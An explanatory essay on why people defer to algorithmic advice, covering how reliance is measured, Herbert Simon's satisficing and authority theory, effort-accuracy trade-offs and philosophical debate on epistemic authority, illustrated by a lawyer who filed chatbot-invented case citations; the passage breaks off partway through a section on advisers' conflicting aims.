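# Why people defer to algorithmic advice: authority, time pressure and cognitive load

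## What deferring to algorithmic advice means and how it is measured

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation from a computer system to a person who makes the final decision. Examples include a suggested diagnosis and a chatbot's answer to a legal question. People often take such advice without checking it. Following it is often sensible, but researchers want to know why people do so and whether they still do when the advice is bad. To study this, researchers in human-computer interaction adopted methods that psychologists had long used to study how people take advice from one another.

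In an Alabama court case, a lawyer used bad advice from ChatGPT. The lawyer, a partner at the firm Butler Snow, asked it for cases supporting a legal position he thought was well established. He inserted the citations it gave him, but the cases did not exist, according to ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings*. The firm filed one of the two affected motions on 12 May 2025, and three days later the opposing side told the judge that the citations appeared to be fabricated, according to the court's order in *Johnson v. Dunn*. In July the judge disqualified three of the firm's lawyers from the case. She noted that the firm had repeatedly warned its staff about the risks of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025).

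The partner could have accepted the citation for several reasons. He may have been in a hurry, and a properly formatted citation for an uncontroversial point may have looked good enough. He may have assumed that the system was more reliable on case law than he was. Or, having asked for support and received it, he may have felt that the tool was serving his aims and seen no reason to suspect it. The same citation ends up in the motion in each case, but the way to prevent a repeat depends on the reason, since extra time would help a hurried lawyer but do little for one who trusted the system more than himself.

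The partner already believed the conclusion and only wanted support for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier research that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinize its reasoning less. Such agreement differs from believing that the AI shares one's aims.

### Deference, reliance and trust

Reliance is the observable behaviour of following advice, whatever the reason. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong. Deference is narrower than reliance, and means following advice because the adviser gave it, without judging its content for oneself. A doctor who compares a suggested diagnosis with the scan and agrees relies on the system without deferring to it, whereas a doctor who accepts the diagnosis without looking at the scan defers, even if the diagnosis is right. A person can also overrely without deferring, by checking a wrong answer carefully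 and missing the mistake.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as an action, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. (Their definition is slightly wider than the one here because it also covers giving a task to a system that should not have it.) People who do not particularly trust a system may still use it to save time or reduce their workload. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

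A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the system.

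Deferring to algorithmic advice can be reasonable. A driver in an unfamiliar city who follows the navigation app has no easy way to check each turn, and the app is usually right. But someone who defers out of habit has no protection when the advice is wrong, and researchers cannot distinguish that habit from sound judgement if a study uses only good advice.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Most experiments use the judge-adviser system, a design borrowed from research on human advice. The participant, called the "judge", makes a first estimate alone, sees an answer from an "adviser", and then makes a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. Here the adviser is an algorithm or something the experimenters present as one. Recording the first estimate lets the experimenters distinguish people who changed their answer because of the advice from people who already agreed with it. Of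 the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence. A few showed the advice at the outset, so they could not measure whether it changed participants' minds.

For numerical answers the usual score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose someone first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, so the person moved halfway to the advice. Staying at 40 gives 0 and adopting 60 gives 1.

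Whether a high weight on advice is reasonable depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person. Suppose that their errors are independent and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let s² be the variance of the person's errors and a² the variance of the adviser's. A final estimate that puts weight w on the advice then has an expected squared error of (1 − w)²s² + w²a², which is smallest at w = s² / (s² + a²). If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, which halves the expected squared error. If the adviser's error variance is a quarter of the person's, the best weight rises to 0.8.

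*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites 0.5 as the rational weight for independent, well-intentioned advice and about 0.3 as the weight people typically give it. The averages it cites for advice from machines are higher, at about 0.45 in a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore and about 0.54 among general practitioners who used an AI system to assess cancer risk. These figures come from different tasks and advisers, so the gap does not by itself show that people favour machines.

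The formula gives no value when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, so the analysis loses every case in which the adviser confirmed what the person already thought. When the advice is close to the first estimate, small changes produce extreme scores. For example, a first guess of 40, advice of 41 and a final answer of 43 give a weight of 3. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative score. Researchers often change negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, may pull the average towards the centre and hide the true size of the effect.

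Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. The score doesn't distinguish moving towards the advice from moving away from it. If the first estimate is 40 and the advice is 60, final estimates of 45 and 30 both score 0.25.

In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The mean score was 0.51. An expert who ignored the AI but gave a slightly different answer the second time would still score above 0, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of the 0.51.

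Averages can mislead too. A mean weight of 0.5 may come from ten people who each moved halfway to the advice, or from five who copied it and five who ignored it. Only the five who copied it seem to be deferring, and even they may have had good reasons for copying it.

### Yes/no tasks and the two kinds of switch

Some decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, don't allow a person to move partway towards the advice. The simplest measure for these decisions is the share of final answers that match the advice, but that share includes answers the person would have given anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) therefore also reports how often people switched to the system's answer when their first answer had differed from it.

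Researchers measure right and wrong switches separately. One measure is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice. The other is the share of right first answers that they drop after wrong advice. Papers usually call the first "relative AI reliance". Instead of the second, they usually report "relative self-reliance", the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice. Someone who handles advice perfectly would correct 100 per cent of the wrong answers and drop none of the right ones. This is close to a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives that definition but criticises the literature for not defining the term well.

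One person can easily score high on both. In this invented example, Ana and Ben each answer 100 yes/no questions and get 65 right on their own. The system gets 75 right. It disagrees with each of them on 50 questions, and is right on 30 of those and wrong on 20. Where it agrees with them, they keep their answers.

| Invented example | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
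| Right answers dropped after wrong advice | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Final answers that match the advice | 90 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Final answers that are right | 73 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

Ana switches to the system's answer at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, and she would have done slightly better by copying the system every time. Ben corrects just as many of his own mistakes and also recognises most of the system's. A study that reported only Ana's accuracy, which improved from 65 to 73, or only her corrections would still count the advice as a success.

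The measured rate of deference also depends on the denominator. In the pathology study, 38 of 560 assessments with the AI's help went from right to wrong after wrong advice, and 29 went from wrong to right after right advice. An assessment counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold that matters for a DNA test. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as a rate of about 7 per cent, but they divide by all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. By the same method, Ana's 16 dropped answers would give a rate of 16 per cent, although she gave up 80 per cent of the right answers that the system contradicted. On average, the experts' estimates did come closer to the true percentages with the AI's help, despite the losses at the threshold.

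*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people use AI advice. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke the recommendation down. A similar split of the results, however, shows that people were no better at telling good advice from bad. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in only 40.0 per cent of trials without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance.

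All of these measures require a first answer, which people often don't give outside the laboratory. Asking for one may also change the behaviour under study, since committing to an answer takes some thinking that people might otherwise have skipped. The two shares don't cover cases in which the person and the system make the same mistake. Older scoring schemes count those as overreliance if the person keeps their answer, but the person may simply have trusted their own judgement.

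Deference to chatbots is even harder to measure with this design. A user may ask a chatbot a dozen questions, accept its argument but reject its recommendation, or keep two sentences of a draft and rewrite the rest. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no correct answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing users' drafts with their final texts, recording whether users open the sources, and planting errors to see who catches them. The lawyer's case is easier to assess than most in one respect, because anyone can look up whether a court decision exists.

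### Names for the patterns, and possible causes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking for oneself, which includes dropping a correct answer for a wrong suggestion. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is accurate, sometimes after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

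These terms describe what people do without explaining why. People short of time and attention may take the first suggestion that seems good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. People may also defer because they think the machine knows more than they do, or because they think its aims match their own. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* names shared values, along with competence, as a basis for trust between people. All three explanations could apply to the same person at once.

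Experiments can partly separate the reasons people defer to advice. Researchers can shorten the time allowed, add a second task or make the advice harder to check, and see whether people follow more wrong suggestions. They can also keep the advice identical and change what participants believe about the adviser's knowledge or priorities. One weakness is that 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis recruited novices, often for tasks unrelated to their expertise. Studies of designers who think aloud as they work, and evidence from workplaces, courts and everyday chatbot use, come closer to decisions with real consequences for the people making them, but they give researchers much less control over the cause.

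## Theory: how limited time and attention make a suggestion good enough

The idea that people take the first suggestion that seems good enough comes from Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s on how people choose when they can't work out the best option. People can accept a machine's suggestion without believing anything special about the machine, because it is often the first suggestion they see.

### Simon's model of choice

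Economic theory traditionally assumed a decision-maker who knows every option and its consequences and picks the best. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. He replaced this decision-maker with one who has limited information and limited ability to compute. This idea is known as bounded rationality, a term Simon first used in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper.

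Simon's chooser divides possible outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory at a line called the aspiration level, without ranking them further. The chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one, so the aspiration level also determines when the search stops. When a choice has several aspects, such as the price, size and location of a house, each aspect can have its own level, so the buyer doesn't have to decide how much money an extra bedroom is worth.

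Settling for a good enough option saves a great deal of work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. He could examine fewer than 100 lines of play if he looked only for a clearly winning position.

The aspiration level tends to rise during a search when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Simon described people who respond to failure by looking further, instead of lowering their standard, as more persistent.

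Simon's own example was a person selling a house. Suppose a seller refuses anything below $18,000 on the first day and lowers this minimum by $1,000 after each day without an acceptable offer. The best offers on the first four days are $14,000, $16,500, $16,200 and $19,000. She refuses the first two, because her minimum on the second day is $17,000. On the third day her minimum is $16,000, so she accepts the $16,200. This is less than the offer she refused the day before, and she sells before the $19,000 offer arrives.

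Simon also worked out what a fully informed seller would do. Her lowest acceptable price on any day should equal what she can expect to get by waiting. Suppose that each day's best offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000 and that she must sell by a fixed date. On the last day she takes any offer and can expect $15,000, so the day before she should refuse anything lower. That day's offer has a 50% chance of being higher, in which case it averages $17,500, so with two days left she can expect 0.5 × 17,500 + 0.5 × 15,000 = $16,250. Repeating the calculation gives her lowest acceptable price for each earlier day.

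| Days left, counting today | Lowest offer worth taking | Expected sale price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | $15,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $16,250 |
| 3 | $16,250 | $16,953 |
| 4 | $16,953 | $17,417 |

Her standard falls as the deadline approaches even though she calculates perfectly, so accepting less under time pressure is not necessarily careless. But she has to know how likely each offer is on every remaining day. Simon thought people without this knowledge would act roughly like the first seller, who started high, watched the offers and adjusted.

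Simon introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). He showed how a creature with very simple mental abilities could still meet its needs by satisficing, if its method suited its surroundings. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of Simon's model, shows how much the creature's range of vision matters when food is rare.

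Some later studies found people searching in this way. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes a 2011 experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin in which participants had to work out each option's value from a set of positive and negative numbers. They switched to better options as they found them and stopped once they had one above a certain value. In a 2016 study of the online used-car market, nearly all dealers set a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Neither study involved advice, so they support Simon's account of how people search but don't show that it explains deference.

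### The machine's suggestion as the first option

If people take the first satisfactory option, the order in which they see the options strongly affects which one they choose. Simon admitted that no theory predicts this order for a choice such as a chess move. In a house sale, the order depends on when buyers make their offers. Software also determines the order when it displays an answer before the user has thought of one.

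Suppose a lawyer needs a case to support a routine point and will accept any decision from a suitable court that supports the point and has a proper citation. Searching a legal database takes several minutes for each candidate, while a chatbot produces a citation and a fluent summary in seconds, with almost no effort from her. She checks the citation and summary against these criteria, finds nothing wrong, and stops searching without opening the case.

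Fluent writing and correct formatting help the suggestion pass because she can judge them at a glance. Checking whether the case exists takes longer. If her standard covers only what she can see on the screen, a made-up case can meet it as easily as a real one.

Simon's definition is stricter than "good enough" suggests, because a person accepts an option only if every outcome they consider possible is satisfactory. A lawyer who thought the case might be made up would have to look it up before accepting it. She could accept it unread only if that possibility didn't occur to her or she didn't mind being wrong. On this reading, limited attention leads to deference partly because people don't think of how a suggestion could fail.

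The theory predicts that people will adopt a suggestion more often if they see it before they have an answer of their own, because a satisficer who already has an acceptable answer has little reason to consider another. In most judge-adviser experiments, participants give their own answer before they see the advice, so these experiments may underestimate how often people accept the first suggestion in everyday use.

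The moving aspiration level makes other predictions less clear. Someone who has struggled with a problem for an hour should have a lower standard and accept a weaker suggestion. But acceptable answers are easy to find when a chatbot can write another draft in seconds, and that should raise the person's standard. Simon called his principle "vague", and it doesn't specify which effect is stronger. Researchers could make the theory fit almost any result unless they measure people's standards separately, for example by asking beforehand what an acceptable answer must contain.

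### A weak test and no test

Satisficing includes a test, even if a weak one. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis and finds it plausible has judged its content, though not carefully, so only a doctor who accepts it without reading it is deferring in the strict sense.

Researchers could distinguish people who check a suggestion poorly from those who don't check it at all by planting errors that vary in how obvious they are. A suggested drug dose a hundred times too high should stop anyone who reads it, but it won't stop someone who doesn't. Both groups may miss a dose 20 per cent too high, so a study that used only subtle errors couldn't tell them apart. People who check poorly may need a better idea of what to look for, while those who don't check first need a reason to do so.

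After checking twenty answers and finding them good, a user may decide that the tool is satisfactory and accept the next one without reading it. This is also satisficing, but the user is choosing a tool instead of an answer. Twenty good answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because even a tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of getting twenty in a row right if its errors are independent.

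### Weighing effort against accuracy

Later psychologists asked how people decide which shortcut to use. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, treated the choice as a trade-off between the effort a method takes and its chance of finding the best option. On this account, people have several methods and switch between them as the task changes.

To measure effort, Payne and colleagues broke each method into small steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers, and counted the steps. They then simulated ten methods on randomly generated choices. The most thorough method multiplied the value of each feature by its importance and added up the results for each option. They gave this method an accuracy score of 1 and random choice a score of 0.

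Some shortcuts did almost as well for much less effort. When some features mattered much more than others, picking the option with the best score on the most important feature achieved about 90 per cent of the thorough method's accuracy with about 40 per cent of its effort. Satisficing, which the simulation treated as taking the first option to pass a minimum on every feature, did reasonably well when some options were clearly inferior to others, but very poorly when the researchers had removed those options.

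A limit of 50 steps changed how the methods ranked in accuracy. In one type of problem, the thorough method's accuracy fell from 1 to 0.2, because it often ran out of steps before it had looked at every option. A method that eliminated options feature by feature, starting with the most important, fell only from an average of 0.69 to 0.56. Under severe time pressure, looking quickly at all the options generally worked better than examining a few carefully.

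This weakens the argument that a deadline justifies taking the first suggestion. If five options are on the screen, a hurried person would often do better to scan all five for the feature that matters most. This objection applies less to a chatbot's answer, because the user would have to come up with the alternatives.

Payne and colleagues also tested 16 undergraduates, who chose between gambles either with no time limit or within 15 seconds. The students had to move a cursor over a box to see each probability or payoff, so the computer could record what they looked at. With the time limit, they opened about 17 boxes on average instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome (40 per cent instead of 37). At first they made worse choices with the time limit, but in the second half of the experiment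 they chose about as well with it as without it.

Under time pressure, the students became more selective as well as faster. They had no adviser, so the experiment didn't test whether people under time pressure follow advice. *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993) sets out the effort-accuracy account at book length. *Effort-Based Strategy Selection in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Rath, 2025) reports results favouring a model in which people switch between optimising and satisficing depending on the task's demands.

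### When checking is worth the effort

A simple rule shows how the effort-accuracy account could apply to advice. It is an illustration, not a formula that anyone has shown people to use. A person should check a suggestion if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance, as the person sees it, that the suggestion is wrong, d is the chance that checking would catch the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong suggestion and c is the cost of checking.

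Suppose a user thinks that a suggestion has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, that a check would catch 60 per cent of errors and that an undetected error would take 10 minutes to fix. Checking then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.6 minutes, so a check that takes one minute isn't worth doing. It would be worth doing only if an undetected error took more than about 17 minutes to fix.

A deadline makes the time spent on a check more valuable, even if the check takes no longer. Suppose that fixing an error would take 20 minutes, and that a one-minute check saves 1.2 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If the user would fix the error the next day, and a minute before the deadline is worth two minutes then, the check uses the equivalent of two minutes to save 1.2 and is no longer worth doing. Time pressure could therefore lead a careful person to skip a check that they would make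 on a quieter day.

The rule leads to a very different conclusion for a court filing. If a made-up citation would cause a lawyer 40 hours of trouble, and looking it up takes two minutes and always reveals the problem, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 1 in 1,200. A lawyer who skips the check must either think the tool is almost never wrong or not be weighing the two minutes against the risk at all. Being busy doesn't justify skipping it unless those two minutes are extraordinarily valuable.

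The same rule shows why researchers have trouble separating the possible causes of deference. Time pressure increases c, while a belief that the machine is an expert reduces p, and either change can make someone stop checking. An experiment that shortens the time allowed therefore has to keep beliefs about the machine's accuracy constant, and an experiment that changes those beliefs has to keep c constant.

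Simon wouldn't have called this rule satisficing, because it requires a person to estimate two probabilities and weigh the loss against the time and effort of checking on a single scale. He argued that people generally don't know how much time and effort a search will take and have no fixed weights for comparing different kinds of benefit. In his account, a person judges only whether an option meets the standard. Working out whether a check is worthwhile also takes effort, and could take longer than a one-minute check.

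If people weigh effort against accuracy, they should check a suggestion more often when checking takes ten seconds instead of a minute. A faster check should make little difference to a satisficer, who stops searching once a suggestion meets their standard. Higher stakes should also lead people who weigh effort against accuracy to check more, but they affect a satisficer only by raising the standard or bringing a possible failure to mind.

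### Load from the task and load from the advice

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. A nurse who calculates a drug dose while watching two other patients is under heavy load. A suggested dose should appeal to her because it saves her the calculation, and she has little attention left to check it.

Advice can also add to the load. The nurse may receive a long explanation, an unfamiliar probability score or two conflicting suggestions. She then has to understand the advice and compare it with her own view while doing her job. If this takes more effort than calculating the dose herself, the easiest course may be to ignore the advice, though accepting it without reading the explanation would also save effort.

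For example, the step-counting method might assign 100 steps to answering a question alone, another 60 to comparing that answer with the advice, and 5 to copying the advice. With 200 steps available, a person can work out an answer and compare it with the advice. With only 120, they have to either copy the advice or rely on their own answer without comparing the two. A tighter limit could therefore make some people copy the advice and others ignore it, and the average weight of advice might barely change.

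Whether people follow or ignore advice may depend on when it appears. Someone who has already worked out an answer can ignore the advice with no further effort, whereas someone who sees the advice first can save almost all the work by copying it. Researchers who study cognitive load therefore need to record whether the load comes from the task or the advice, and whether participants had an answer before they saw the advice.

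### Docility

Simon later gave a broader reason why people with limited minds might accept what others tell them, in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990). He called this tendency "docility", by which he meant being "disposed to be taught". People can't test most of what they believe. Many think that lowering their cholesterol would improve their health, for example, without having read the medical evidence or being able to judge it. If they investigated every piece of advice before accepting it, they would lose much of the benefit of learning from others.

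Docile people, who accept what they learn from society, can't easily separate what helps them from what helps others at their expense. Simon compared the resulting loss to a tax. Docile people are still better off if they gain more from learning from others than they lose to this tax. Simon used this argument to explain how altruism could survive natural selection, and measured the gains and losses in numbers of children. His paper presents a mathematical model but no experiment.

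The same reasoning can apply to a tool that gives mostly good advice. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, of which 96 save five minutes each and four waste an hour each. Accepting them all saves 480 − 240 = 240 minutes. If the user instead spends three minutes checking each one and catches every error, the saving falls to 480 − 300 = 180 minutes, so checking leaves the user an hour worse off.

Docility differs from satisficing because the person accepts a belief without comparing its content with a standard. It therefore describes deference in the strict sense more closely than Simon's 1950s model does. It also depends more on the source. *Simon's Selection Theory* identifies a critical assumption in the docility model, that social organisations know better than individuals do. In Simon's account, societies that teach useful behaviour grow faster than those that don't, so their teachings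 have passed a kind of test. A chatbot's new answer to an unusual question has passed no such test, even if the chatbot learned from a great deal of human writing. Whether people should be docile towards it depends on how good its answers are, which is a separate question from why they might think it knows better than they do.

### Are these shortcuts errors?

Researchers disagree about whether satisficing is a failure of reasoning or a sensible response to limited resources. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky compared people's judgements with rational choice theory and treated departures from it as errors. Artinger and colleagues argue that Simon meant something different, and quote his remark that "Bounded rationality is not irrationality."

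According to Artinger and colleagues, satisficing usually does worse than calculating the best choice when people know all the options, outcomes and probabilities. When people can't know these things, or the problem is too large to solve, there may be no best choice to calculate. Artinger and colleagues argue that researchers should then compare simple and complex methods by their results, and that simple ones sometimes perform better.

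In experiments on advice, researchers often know the right answers and the adviser's accuracy, though participants may know neither. The researchers can therefore calculate how much weight people should have given the advice and call any difference an error. Someone using a new chatbot at work usually has no reliable figure for its accuracy on the task at hand, and may never find out which answers were wrong. A habit of accepting suggestions can work well on routine questions and fail when the user moves to harder ones, where the tool makes more mistakes.

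Jemielniak's *The Optimization Trap* draws on Simon to argue that AI often makes organisations less rational. Once a system's recommendations are part of an organisation's routine, they can become defaults that employees find hard to contest. Checking would then take more effort, because an employee who finds an error must also persuade others to depart from the recommendation. Jemielniak also notes that professionals often criticise algorithmic systems or work around them, so people won't necessarily follow a default.

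In her reply, *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska calls this a partial reading of Simon, who spent much of his later career on AI research. She argues that he meant bounded rationality to describe both human and machine thinking, not to defend human intuition against machines. She also objects that Jemielniak compares AI with an idealised picture of human judgement, when organisations without AI also overlook warnings and follow bad routines. Her objection applies to individual users as well. A hurried employee who accepts a suggestion may make mistakes, but that decision should be compared with the one the employee would have made alone in the same few minutes.

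## Theory: how perceived expertise and shared values lead people to defer

Satisficing can lead a hurried person to accept a suggestion from any source. The other two explanations, that the source seems to know more or to want the same things, depend on what the person thinks of the source. Herbert Simon included both in his theory of organisations several years before his papers on satisficing.

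### Simon on accepting authority

In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon defined subordinates as accepting authority when they let a superior's decision guide what they do without examining its merits for themselves. The superior wants them to go along with the decision and doesn't try to convince them, although Simon noted that managers usually mix authority with persuasion. His definition is close to what deference means here.

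Authority in this sense doesn't require rank. In one of Simon's examples, an executive accepts his secretary's authority when he leaves a decision about filing cabinets to her and accepts her recommendation without reviewing it. A user who accepts a chatbot's answer without reviewing it has also accepted its authority, although the chatbot can't punish anyone for ignoring it.

A year earlier, in the article *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon had described a subordinate who follows a decision "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits". That wording also covers a nurse who thinks a dose is wrong and gives it anyway. She obeys but doesn't defer in the strict sense, because she has judged the dose for herself. Researchers can't distinguish her from a nurse who never considered whether the dose was right by looking only at final decisions, so they have to ask nurses what they thought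 of the dose.

People accept authority only up to a point. Simon called the range of decisions a subordinate will follow the "zone of acceptance", and expected disobedience outside it. Punishment can widen the zone, but he thought habit, leadership and "community of purpose" were at least as important. A programmer might accept a variable name suggested by software at a glance, read a suggested function line by line, and refuse to run a suggested command that deletes a database. A researcher who measured deference only on variable names would therefore learn little about how programmers respond to such commands.

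Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, worked out when it is rational to accept authority and within what limits. He compared a sales contract, which specifies what the buyer will get, with an employment contract, under which the worker lets the employer choose the tasks within agreed limits. An employment contract makes sense when the employer doesn't yet know which tasks will be needed and the worker doesn't much mind which ones they are. By the same reasoning, people should defer most readily when they don't much mind which answer they get, as with the layout of a routine letter, even if they don't think the adviser is an expert.

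People can also accept authority as a standing policy. Simonsen's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994) quotes a passage in which a subordinate adopts a general rule of letting another person's decisions guide his choices, without deliberating about those decisions. Someone with such a rule doesn't decide case by case whether to check the advice. Making checks quicker might therefore not change their behaviour until something, such as an embarrassing mistake, makes them reconsider the rule.

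Simon gave three reasons why organisations leave decisions to a few people: coordination, expertise and accountability. Ten people building a boat will do better with one mediocre plan than with ten different ones, so they have a reason to follow the shared plan even if each could draw a better one. Someone alone with a chatbot has nobody to coordinate with, so their reason for deferring is more likely to be expertise, which is also the reason philosophers have focused on.

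### Authority over beliefs

The philosopher Joseph Raz asked when a person should obey someone else instead of deciding alone. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that one person has authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying directives than by working out what to do. Raz also held that a directive replaces a person's own reasons in the decision rather than adding to them. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator defeat the purpose if they keep acting on their own view of the case after she rules.

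*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) analyses Stephen Darwall's counterexample to the normal justification thesis and Raz's reply. Darwall's general position is that being a good guide doesn't give anyone the right to command. This matters less for advice, which people are usually free to ignore.

Linda Zagzebski, who answered reviewers of her book *Epistemic Authority* in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), applied Raz's ideas to belief. On her account, a person treats a source as an epistemic authority when they let its word replace their own weighing of the evidence. This is justified if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the source believes than by working it out alone. Her preemption thesis holds that they should then adopt the source's belief, and treat the fact that the source holds it as a reason that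 replaces all their others.

Suppose again that the adviser's error variance is 1 and the person's is 4. By the formula in the first section, the best weight on the advice is then 0.8. Someone who copies the adviser has an expected squared error of 1, while someone who uses the best weight has one of 0.8, so taking one's own estimate into account can improve accuracy. But only weights between 0.6 and 1 do better than copying. At a weight of 0.5 the expected squared error is 1.25, and at 0.3, roughly the weight people typically give advice, it is 2.05, about twice the error from copying. Preemption may therefore be sensible for people who overrate their own judgement, even though it wastes information.

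Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), accepts that an authority's word replaces other reasons but rejects Zagzebski's explanation of why this is rational. He thinks she overlooks important differences between authority over actions and authority over beliefs. A traffic rule, for instance, can make driving on the left the right thing to do, but a doctor's opinion can't make a diagnosis true.

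Christoph Jäger objects to preemption itself in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). His objection is strongest when a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. For example, a student might prove a theorem and then learn that her professor believes it too. Under preemption, she should replace her proof with the fact that the professor agrees, which seems a bad exchange. A defender could reply that she still has and understands the proof, and merely stops counting it as extra support. That is reasonable if the professor has already taken the same proof into account, since it would otherwise be counted twice, but less reasonable if the student has noticed something the professor hasn't.

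Jennifer Lackey objects to preemption because people who set aside their own reasons seem to have no way to catch a mistaken or dishonest expert. She thinks they should treat experts as advisers and weigh what they say as evidence. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption by arguing that an authority's view undermines the layperson's reasons by showing that they are a poor guide to the question. Defenders can add that preemption applies only while there are good grounds for regarding the source as an authority, and that an outrageous claim can remove those grounds.

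That reply is a large concession, because a person has to read and judge a claim to find it outrageous. Someone who trusts an expert but watches for absurdities may behave exactly like a satisficer with a low standard. The dispute over preemption continues, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what people would still owe to better-informed sources if the thesis were false.

### Whether software can be an epistemic authority

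On the usual view, an epistemic authority holds a belief and intends to pass it on, and AI systems probably do neither. Jäger (2022) writes in *Epistemic Authority* that we ascribe such authority to people because of their good relation to truth, knowledge or understanding, and he traces the authority of instruments back to people. Rico Hauswald has argued for revising the usual view so that an AI system could qualify. Replying to him in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues that large language models can't be epistemic authorities if they can't take responsibility for what they produce. When a judge penalised the Butler Snow lawyers over made-up citations, nobody could hold the chatbot responsible for them.

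In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that the prevailing view in philosophy of science can't explain why it is acceptable for scientists to depend on AI systems. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work that they can't check. According to the prevailing view, this takes trust as well as reliance, and only agents who are accountable for their actions can be trusted in that way. Many fields now use opaque AI systems that aren't accountable for anything.

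Some scholars argue that people have a duty to rely on a sufficiently accurate AI system. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) reject this in *Experts or Authorities?*. Drawing on virtue epistemology, which ties knowledge to the abilities of the knower, they argue that AI systems lack the understanding that expertise requires. They accept that a human and an AI system working together can be both expert and authority. The system alone can have only a weak kind of authority in some contexts, according to a summary from IBME, a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich.

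A user can treat a system as an authority whichever philosopher is right. The explanation for deference depends on perceived expertise, the belief that the adviser knows more about the question than oneself. This belief can be true for one question and false for the next.

### Why the adviser's aims matter

Most recommendations combine facts with a choice of goals. Simon illustrated this with plans for a new street. Engineers can estimate how long each type of pavement will last and what it will cost, but the choice of design also depends on how much the town cares about fast traffic, safety, property values and the burden on taxpayers. An engineer who cared mainly about speed could get the facts right and still recommend a street that residents would hate.

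Conflicting aims can affect numerical advice too. Suppose a customer and a shop assistant each estimate how much paint a room needs. The customer's errors have a standard deviation of 2 litres and the assistant's 1 litre, so an honest assistant's estimate should get a weight of 0.8. Now suppose the assistant earns commission and, without telling the customer, adds b litres to every estimate. If s and a are the customer's and assistant's standard deviations and w is the weight on the assistant's estimate, the expected squared error is (1 − w)²s² + w²(a² + b²), which is smallest when w = s² / (s² + a² + b²).

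| Litres added | Best weight if the assistant's own errors average out at 1 litre (standard deviation) | Best weight if the assistant knows the exact amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

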